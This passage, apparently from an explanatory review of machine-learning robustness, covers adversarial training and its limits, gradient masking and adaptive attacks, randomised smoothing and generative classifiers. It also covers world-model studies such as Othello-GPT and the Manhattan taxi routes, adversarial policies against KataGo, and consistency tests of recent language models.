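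The formula helped them train a network that reached 73.71%, a record at the time, using more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. But it also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that matching people would take about 10^30 operations. That is a billion times as many, or about 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. Such a long extrapolation is uncertain, and it assumes that methods don't improve. The current record of 75.28% comes from a network of the same design that its developers modified after training.

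To find out why the curve levels off at 90%, three team members and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 perturbed images that the team's best network got wrong. If people got all the other images right, average human accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, because the perturbation had made the original object unrecognisable or created a convincing picture of something else.

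When they removed these images, the network's robust accuracy rose to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. A perturbation within a budget of 8/255 can therefore change the right answer, though three judges from the research team are too few to establish exactly how often. Perturbations that fool a robust network can change what people see, which suggests that the network relies on some of the same features as people.

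Later studies also found limits to the benefits of scale. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) found that, for networks with a built-in limit on how quickly their output can change, each doubling of the dataset helped less than the one before. The gains eventually stopped unless the network grew too.

The results for text are more encouraging. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes language models of different sizes that learned text classification tasks, such as spam detection, and then underwent adversarial training against a gradient-guided search for misleading strings. The aim was to reduce the attack's success rate to 10%. Larger models needed less computation to reach this target, relative to the computation used in their original training. But no model reached it when the training attack only tried random strings.

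### Protection against other perturbations

Robustness to one kind of perturbation may not extend to another, or even to a larger perturbation of the same kind. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained small networks to recognise clothing in the Fashion-MNIST images, with budgets of a tenth and a fifth of the pixel range:

| Training | Unaltered images | Budget of 0.1 | Budget of 0.2 |
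|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget of 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, budget of 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Doubling the attack's budget nearly eliminated the protection of the network trained at 0.1. The adversarial objective covers only input changes within the budget used in training, so training can leave the decision boundary just outside that budget.

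Measuring the perturbation differently has a milder effect. Huang and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 network that was trained against changes of up to 8/255 per value and has a robust accuracy of 70.69% against changes of that size. Its robust accuracy is 69.78% against changes with an L2 length of up to 0.5, compared with 87.28% for the leader on the L2 benchmark. The L2 limit lets an adversary concentrate the change on a few pixels and alter them by far more than 8/255, which is larger than any change used in training.

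### When the test is too weak

All these scores are upper bounds, and some defences look stronger than they are because they hide the gradient that the search needs. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to a few brightness levels before classifying the picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. A slightly larger change could still push the pixel to the next level and help fool the network. Random defences cause a related problem, because the gradient from one random draw may not apply to the next.

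An adaptive attack is tailored to a particular defence, for instance by averaging the gradient over many random draws. RobustBench relies on AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, but also accepts results from adaptive attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) recounts that AutoAttack's developers re-tested more than 50 defended networks and found that many of the published robust accuracies were too high, some by more than ten points. Measured robust accuracy still depends on the choice of attack. For one CIFAR-10 network in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), it ranged from 48.10% to 60.44%.

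DiffPure, a defence from 2022, adds random noise to a picture, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, and passes the cleaned picture to an ordinary classifier. This was meant to remove the adversarial perturbation along with the noise, and early tests on CIFAR-10 gave a robust accuracy of 71.29% against perturbations of up to 8/255. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) attacked it again with exact gradients and a better step size, and the accuracy fell to 44.53%. The cleaned pictures still showed the right object, but enough of the perturbation survived to fool the classifier. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a figure of 45.83% from another re-test.

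In August 2026, Durgule examined whether the progress of a PGD search shows how robust a network is. During searches with a budget of 0.1, the average loss of the two adversarially trained networks rose to similar levels, 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 differed by 60 percentage points. Durgule concludes that networks with similar loss curves can differ greatly in robustness.

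However, the two networks were also about equally robust at 0.1, the budget at which Durgule recorded the losses. The experiment mainly shows that robustness at one budget is a poor guide to robustness at another. The step at which each image first fooled the network distinguished the two networks better than the average loss did. The study tested only one small network design and one attack, PGD.

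### A guarantee from noisy copies

Randomised smoothing does not depend on the strength of an attack. It classifies many copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. If the vote is clear enough, a theorem guarantees that no perturbation with an L2 length below R can change the winner:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is a lower bound on the winning class's share of the votes, and p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. If σ is 0.25 and the winner gets at least 99% of the votes, then

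R = 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33) = 0.58

A perturbation moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap. If the shift is less than 0.58, they overlap enough for the winning class to keep more than half the votes, whatever the shape of the decision boundary. A flat boundary is the worst case, which is why 2.33 also appeared in Ford and colleagues' calculation of the distance to the nearest error. The guarantee covers only the vote, so the underlying network can still have adversarial examples much closer to the picture.

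The program doesn't know the true shares, so it estimates them from a sample. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the 99.9% confidence lower bound on p_A is only 0.99993, which limits R to about 0.95 when σ is 0.25. More noise raises this limit but makes the pictures harder to recognise. The guarantee is also weak for perturbations that change every pixel. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change equally, an L2 length of 0.58 allows each value to change by only about 2.7/255.

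### Classifying with a model of the inputs

Everything so far still trains a network to predict the label from the image. A generative classifier instead learns p(x | y), the probability of an image given its class, and works backwards with Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) × p(y) / (sum of p(x | k) × p(k) over all classes k)

If cats and dogs are equally common and a picture is four times as probable under "cat" as under "dog", the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.8. The classifier has to model the whole picture, so one might expect it to be harder to mislead with a shortcut or a small perturbation.

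A diffusion model's errors can be used to estimate p(x | y), which the model does not give directly. The program adds known noise to the picture, and the model predicts that noise assuming the picture belongs to a given class, such as "cat". The program repeats this for every class at many noise levels. The average error, suitably weighted, approximates −log p(x | y) plus a constant, so the program picks the class with the smallest error. Average errors of 10 for "cat" and 12 for "dog" would give probabilities of 88% and 12%. For text, a language model learns to generate text that follows a class marker, and the classifier picks the marker that makes the input text most probable.

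Li and colleagues compared generative classifiers with standard training on five tests in which a misleading feature stops predicting the label. In Waterbirds, for example, the background usually matches the type of bird, and the hardest group is birds on the wrong background. The table shows accuracy on the hardest group or, for tissue slides, on images from a new hospital. The middle column gives the best of three methods designed to reduce reliance on misleading features.

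| Test | Standard training | Best of three remedies | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| Hair colour (CelebA) | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon) | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did best on all five, although its lead over the best remedy was small for hair colour. On ordinary test data, it was better than standard training in three cases but much worse on comments, at 79.8% compared with 90.6%.

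The advantage seems to arise because a generative model can always make its training examples more probable, so it keeps learning from them. An ordinary classifier, as with simplicity bias, learns little more from most examples once it can classify them correctly using a shortcut. In the comments test, the gradients from typical examples soon shrank to almost nothing for the ordinary classifier but not for the generative one.

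Learning to model the inputs was not enough by itself. Li and colleagues trained another network to predict the text followed by its label. Its accuracy on the hardest group was 35.4%, almost the same as the 35.7% of an identical network trained to predict only the label. The network of the same design that classified using a separate model of the text for each class reached 61.4%.

A generative classifier can't avoid every shortcut either. A perfect generative model of the images would give the same probabilities as a perfect ordinary classifier, because Bayes' rule is an identity. In the earlier example, where the background was a more reliable cue than the visible shape, the generative model would still assign a probability of 0.68 to "camel" for a clearly visible cow on sand. Generative training can help when a reliable feature exists and ordinary training neglects it.

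An experiment with artificial data supports this. Li and colleagues trained two linear classifiers, one generative and one ordinary, on data with a true feature, a shortcut that was right 90% of the time, and over a thousand features of pure noise. When the true feature was very consistent within each class, the generative classifier relied very little on the shortcut after 16 examples, while the ordinary classifier needed thousands to reach that point. When the true feature was four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary classifier on both ordinary data and examples where the shortcut was wrong.

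### Are generative classifiers harder to fool with small perturbations?

In theory, diffusion classifiers can resist small input changes. Chen and colleagues showed that an ideal diffusion classifier, with the lowest possible error on a given set of examples, chooses a class by how close the input is to the real examples of each class. This resembles the nearest-centre rule, which was far more robust than the trained networks in the work on clustered data. A real diffusion model only approximates the ideal, so the researchers first adjust each picture to make it more probable under the model, then classify it.

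Their classifier reached a robust accuracy of 75.67% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without adversarial training. This is about the same as the current RobustBench leader's score, but the two scores come from different tests. RobustBench excludes methods that use randomness or optimisation when classifying, because stronger attacks have often broken them. Against types of perturbation that adversarially trained networks had not encountered in training, the classifier did more than 30 percentage points better than those networks. The attacks were adaptive, and the gradients varied little between random draws, so hidden gradients are a less likely explanation for the result than they were for DiffPure. But the 75.67% is still an upper bound on the classifier's robust accuracy.

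Proven accuracy is lower than accuracy measured under attack, but stronger attacks cannot reduce it. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) combined a diffusion classifier with randomised smoothing. The combination classified 91.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. It was guaranteed to classify 82.2% correctly under any perturbation up to an L2 length of 0.25, 70.7% up to 0.5 and 54.5% up to 0.75. Without smoothing, the guarantee held only up to an average length of 0.156. The unsmoothed classifier may be more robust than that, because the proof has to assume that its output changes as fast as possible along the whole perturbation.

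Other claims about diffusion models have held up less well. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) proposes training a small classifier on a diffusion model's internal features, and reports good robustness without adversarial training. Huang and colleagues found that the classifier's accuracy under attack dropped substantially when the attack averaged over its random noise. When they removed the randomness from a similar classifier, it resisted small perturbations better than a standard network but was not competitive with adversarially trained networks.

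Results from their own method suggest that modelling the inputs does help somewhat. With 1 million generated images, matching the diffusion model's features raised robust accuracy from 63.35% to 64.09%. When they replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy fell to 62.62%, so training on noisy images does not explain the small gain.

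Generative classifiers are also slow. With ten classes and 1,000 noise levels, a simple version would need 10,000 runs of the diffusion model to classify one picture. Chen and colleagues cut the computation by a factor of 10 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet, but Li and colleagues still describe the amount of computation diffusion-based classifiers need as impractical.

Generative classifiers may also categorize images more as people do. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, in which generative classifiers predicted human judgements of disputed images better than ordinary classifiers did. Nobody has yet run that test on generative classifiers at ImageNet scale.

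## Do large recent models learn how their problem works, and does that steady them?

A network can do well on its cost function with or without representing the mechanism behind its data, so only experiments can show what a particular network has learned. This is hard to test in large models because nobody can write down the correct internal representation of everything in their training data. Researchers therefore began with tasks they understood completely: a board game, a kind of addition, a street map and the motion of planets.

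### A board reconstructed from moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs that it encloses, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one disc. The legal moves therefore depend on the current colours of the discs, some of which may have flipped several times.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on lists of Othello moves such as "C5". *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) notes that the network was trained to predict the next move without being given the rules. After training on games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy.

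Memorising whole games cannot explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves, and in one experiment the researchers trained the model only on games that began with three of them. Its error rate on games that began with the fourth was still only 0.02%.

The researchers then trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a fact from a network's internal activity, and used them to recover the colour of the disc on each square. The later study found that the board is especially easy to read if the probe classifies discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, instead of by whether they are black or white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board's layout from them with up to 99% accuracy.

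A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers edited Othello-GPT's activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, even when no real game could have produced that board. This showed that the network used its representation of the board to choose moves, and it had learned that representation from the prediction task alone.

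### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 113, 100 + 20 is 7, because 120 is 7 more than 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly how a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, does these sums.

The network treats each number as a position on a circle. For a frequency k, it represents the number a by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/113, and does the same for b. Multiplying these values together in the right combinations gives the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b. The network then scores every possible answer c:

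score of c = sum over the frequencies k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Every term equals 1 when c is the right answer, because a full turn of the circle makes no difference. A single frequency would barely separate neighbouring answers. For 100 + 20 with k = 1, the right answer, 7, scores 1 and the wrong answer, 8, scores 0.998. Adding a second term with k = 40 raises the score for 7 to 2 and lowers the score for 8 to 0.39. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) says that the original networks used three to eight frequencies.

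Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network used this procedure by removing parts of its activity at particular frequencies and checking that its performance changed as predicted. They also found that the network first memorised its training examples. The circular procedure then grew gradually alongside the memorised answers, which later faded. Judged only by its answers, the network seemed to go suddenly from failing on new sums to solving them, an effect called grokking.

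Memorising the answers had brought the training cost close to zero, so reducing that cost alone would have changed the network little. But the training objective also included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours one compact rule over thousands of memorised answers. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* reports that other researchers found that changing the training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums.

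There are only 12,769 possible sums modulo 113, so researchers can check all of them. A language model's task has no such limit.

### Good directions from an impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each route listed an origin and a destination, then the compass directions from one to the other. They trained one network on shortest routes, another on shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks between the two points.

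All three networks gave good directions. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and the first network found the shortest route 97% of the time.

Choosing legal next moves is weak evidence that a model tracks the state of a game, as Vafa and colleagues show with a simplified version of Connect 4. Two players drop discs into seven columns that can each hold 1,000 discs. A program that picks columns at random keeps no record of the board, but its move is legal in over 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

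They therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same corner and have the same destination, the same directions should be possible from there. The network trained on shortest routes treated such pairs alike only 10% of the time, and the network trained on random walks did so 50% of the time. To draw a map from the third network's routes, the researchers had to include streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate as the network's errors produced a map much closer to the real one.

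Next, they forced the networks to take detours by replacing some of their turns with other legal ones. The first four columns of the table show how often the networks still produced a valid route when each turn had the stated chance of being replaced. The last two columns come from a later study of the same networks.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 75% | Intersections represented reliably | Streets recovered |
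|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% | 99.6% | 89.2% |

Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello. A version of Othello-GPT trained on random games still played almost perfectly after being forced to make moves it hadn't chosen, but one trained on championship games failed immediately. Strong players avoid most legal moves, just as shortest routes leave out most turns. A network trained on such data can predict well without learning what happens after moves it never sees.

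### A faithful map that the network misreads

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) replied in *World Modeling in Transformers*, the later study in the table. They looked inside the random-walk network and found an accurate map. They could tell from the network's activity which intersection the taxi had reached, with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. Given the representation of an intersection and a direction, they could also predict the representation of the next intersection for 89.2% of the streets they tested.

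They "teleported" the taxi to test whether the network used this map. Each test involved two intersections that were one move from the destination, but in different directions. When they replaced the network's representation of the first intersection with that of the second, its next move was right for the second intersection in 93% of 200 cases. Its move was never right for that intersection without the edit, and was right only 8% of the time when the edit used random intersections.

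A separate part of the network's activity indicated the direction of the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

They attribute the impossible map to superposition, which means storing many features in few dimensions. Superposition may also make image classifiers fragile. The network stores thousands of intersections mostly within 244 dimensions, so their representations overlap. Its signal for the current position weakens when the taxi has travelled for a long time and is still far from its destination, which almost never happens on the training routes. The representation of another intersection can then outweigh that signal and produce an illegal turn. Many of these mix-ups don't cause errors, because intersections with similar representations tend to have the same legal turns.

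Strengthening the correct position signal during each ride should therefore help, and it did. It raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the success rate in a severe detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%. But more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so the weak signal accounts for only part of the problem.

The reply holds only for the random-walk network. The other two had a compass but only a poor map. Network size does not explain the difference, because one of them was as large as the random-walk network. Vafa and colleagues' probe could read the current intersection from the shortest-route network 91% of the time, so that network had some information about position, but not enough to handle detours on one turn in ten.

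Changing the objective may also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports better reconstructed maps from networks that also learn to predict their own next internal state. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison of two networks of the same size, this method raised the share of streets recovered from 81.9% to 94.8%, but success in the detour test only from 77.5% to 78.5%. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several turns at once makes a network more consistent and better at handling detours, although its detour test replaced only 1% of turns.

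### Planets without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions account for all the variation.

To find out whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity, they trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet. According to the law, this force is proportional to

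(mass of the planet × mass of the sun) / distance²

A network that already represented these quantities should need few examples to learn to predict forces, but this network's predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas found a different law for each of five groups of solar systems, and none was right. One law made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × the first mass)), which does not depend on distance.

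The test itself may have caused some of the failure. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, but also tried to read the force from the network's activity without changing its weights. On unfamiliar systems, a simple linear probe's values had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a probe that used only the raw positions. After the extra training, the correlation was 0.05. Every star in the extra training data had the same mass, and the network's representations of speed and distance were weaker after that training.

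Extra training can also make a network look better than it was. In simulations of exploding stars, the original network predicted badly, and a linear probe found almost no sign of the gas's energy. After extra training on energy, the correlation rose to 0.71. A test that changes the weights can therefore hide what a network has learned or teach it something new. The same concern applies to another result from Vafa and colleagues, who trained Othello networks further to output the board. The boards were often wrong but allowed the right set of legal moves.

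The linear probe is limited too, because it shows only that a network's activity contains an approximate value for the force, not that the network uses this value to predict the orbit. Unlike Beckmann and colleagues, Internò and colleagues did not edit the value to see whether the predicted orbit changed.

### Ellipses or forces?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the original study encoded positions. That study divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals about 2 million kilometres wide and gave each interval its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those for opposite ends of the solar system. The network had to learn which intervals were close together, and learned this only roughly.

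Liu and colleagues trained new networks on exact coordinates and added noise to the past positions so that the networks learned to cope with their own small errors. They then varied how many past positions a network could use. With 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less accurately (about 0.9). With only two positions, probes recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the dimensions of the ellipse less accurately (about 0.9).

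Newton's laws explain the difference. Over a short time step, a planet's next position is approximately

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network given only two positions therefore needs the acceleration, which depends on the force. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse through them and continue along the curve, much as Kepler did before Newton explained why orbits have that shape.

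The ellipse-fitting networks also made more accurate predictions, because many past positions help to average out the noise. Training to minimise the prediction error therefore does not favour Newton's method when a network has a long record of positions. Liu and colleagues got networks to learn the force by withholding earlier positions that would have reduced the error.

Sometimes the data fit both the right law and a wrong one. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) gives the example of an object moving in a circle at distance 1 from the centre. A force that falls with the square of the distance and a force that grows in proportion to distance can produce the same motion, so even an endless, perfect recording would fit both. But at distance 2, the first force gives an acceleration of 0.25 and the second gives 2. Vafa and colleagues' simulations included many different orbits,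 so this ambiguity does not explain their result.

Larger video-generation models give mixed results. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) finds that models trained only to predict pixels reproduce physical laws to varying degrees. Two models trained from scratch on the test data fitted it more closely than the large pretrained ones, but failed on unfamiliar scenes that the pretrained models could handle.

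Making a video model bigger can improve some parts of its physics and worsen others. *Principia* (2026) compares two sizes of the video model Cosmos, with 2 billion and 14 billion parameters. The larger one scored 0.29 points higher on friction and 0.24 points higher on pendulums, but 0.09 points lower on how objects bounce. In the Wan family of models, the larger version did better on friction but slightly worse on momentum.

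### How a superhuman Go program loses

KataGo plays Go far better than any human professional. Like similar programs, it combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search that tries possible moves. The search applies the exact rules of the game, so the program does not have to learn how a move changes the board.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to beat the Go program KataGo. Its best strategy is to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group and then to surround the ring. KataGo does not respond to the danger until it is too late to save the ring. The attack worked even when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions per move. One of the researchers learned to play it without a computer's help and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

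KataGo's developer then added examples of the attack to the training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the attack still won 65% of games against the December 2023 program. After KataGo trained further on that attack and another one, a third version won 56% of games against the May 2024 program, even when the program examined 65,536 positions per move. The added training made the attack less reliable but did not remove the weakness.

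These moves are plainly visible, unlike the small perturbations used against image classifiers, but the cause may be similar. KataGo learns mostly by playing against itself, and such rings seldom arise in those games, so misjudging them adds very little to its training loss. KataGo had the exact rules built in but was still vulnerable, because it relied on a learned judgement to decide which moves were worth exploring.

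### When the question changes but the task does not

Language models can also fail when someone changes a question without changing how to solve it. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced GSM-Symbolic, which rewrites school mathematics problems with different names and numbers. Models of the time often scored lower when only the numbers changed, and lower still when a problem included an irrelevant remark. The researchers took this as evidence that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning.

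Vafa and colleagues' taxi study included a similar test of GPT-4. The model solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues fixed everyone's place. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it accepted the same further clues for both sets only 21% of the time. These models are now several generations old.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It used 136 groups of four questions. The questions in a group require the same skill but differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

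The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which requires 16 right answers in a row. Those five models averaged 85.8%.

| Model | Single attempts | All 16 attempts in a group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 80.5% |
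| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Much of the drop comes from requiring 16 correct answers in a row. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread randomly over all its attempts, it would meet that requirement only 70% of the time. Its actual figure is higher because its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model missed every time, and the rest from questions it sometimes answered correctly.

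When one of the top 12 models failed anywhere in a group, it usually failed on only one of the four questions. A model that lacked a skill should fail most of them, so the errors look more like sensitivity to details than a missing skill.

Different models also tend to fail on the same question. In one group of four versions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, which got 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three versions got 11 wrong answers combined. This resembles the transfer of adversarial examples between networks, although nobody had searched for a change that would fool these models.

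The scores don't measure the error rate on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. People answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final groups correctly, less than the best models did on single attempts. But nobody tested people on all four versions, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%.

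The weakness that GSM-Symbolic exposed has become much smaller but has not disappeared. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 98.3% of questions about mathematics and following exact procedures correctly on all 16 attempts. In 8% of all wrong answers, a model overlooked the detail that had changed and solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise.

Written reasoning seems to account for much of this reliability. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the effort Gemini 4 Carbon spent on reasoning, its score for 16 right answers fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematics and procedures, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on questions about pictures. A model can work through a sum in steps, but more steps help little if it has misread the picture. Visual errors made up 73% of all wrong answers.

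### Small changes to pictures

Even ordinary edits to a picture can change a model's answer. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports tests of Qwen3-VL-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters that answers questions about images. Shifting, padding or cropping a picture changed the model's answer at least once for 16% to 17% of the images, and adding text on top did so for about 24%. None of these edits changed the right answer. Because the model is small, these figures don't show how often the best current models would fail.

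The researchers did not search for the most damaging edit, so a model that passes such a test may still have adversarial examples. Training on varied data alone does not seem to remove that risk, since CLIP confidently matches images of static to text.

*Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) studies subtler changes that arise when people take, process or send pictures. While the model writes its reply, the proposed method weakens the parts of its internal activity linked to changed answers. A combined score for correcting wrong answers and preserving right ones was on average 2.8 points higher than with the best alternative. As with adversarial training, protection did not carry over to every type of change, and the researchers found no single set of directions in the model's internal activity that worked for all of them.

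### Proofs and mistakes

Kelly and colleagues contrast the mistakes in their test with major new mathematics produced by the same generation of models. AI systems contributed to proofs related to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to prime numbers. Computers checked the logic of the proofs.

These proofs are new, so the models can't have only repeated answers from their training data. A long proof also fails if one essential step is wrong, so a system that finds one has to keep track of many exact relationships. But a checked proof is correct however the system found it, so it doesn't show whether the network's weights contain a general model of the subject or whether the system combined many partial methods and wrote down intermediate results.

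A system can also find a proof without being reliable. Suppose it finds a valid proof in one attempt out of ten. If the attempts are independent, it has a 99.997% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a proof checker can discard the failures. The same system would almost never get sixteen right answers in a row. When a model counts the mugs in a photograph, there is usually no such checker, and people see its first answer.
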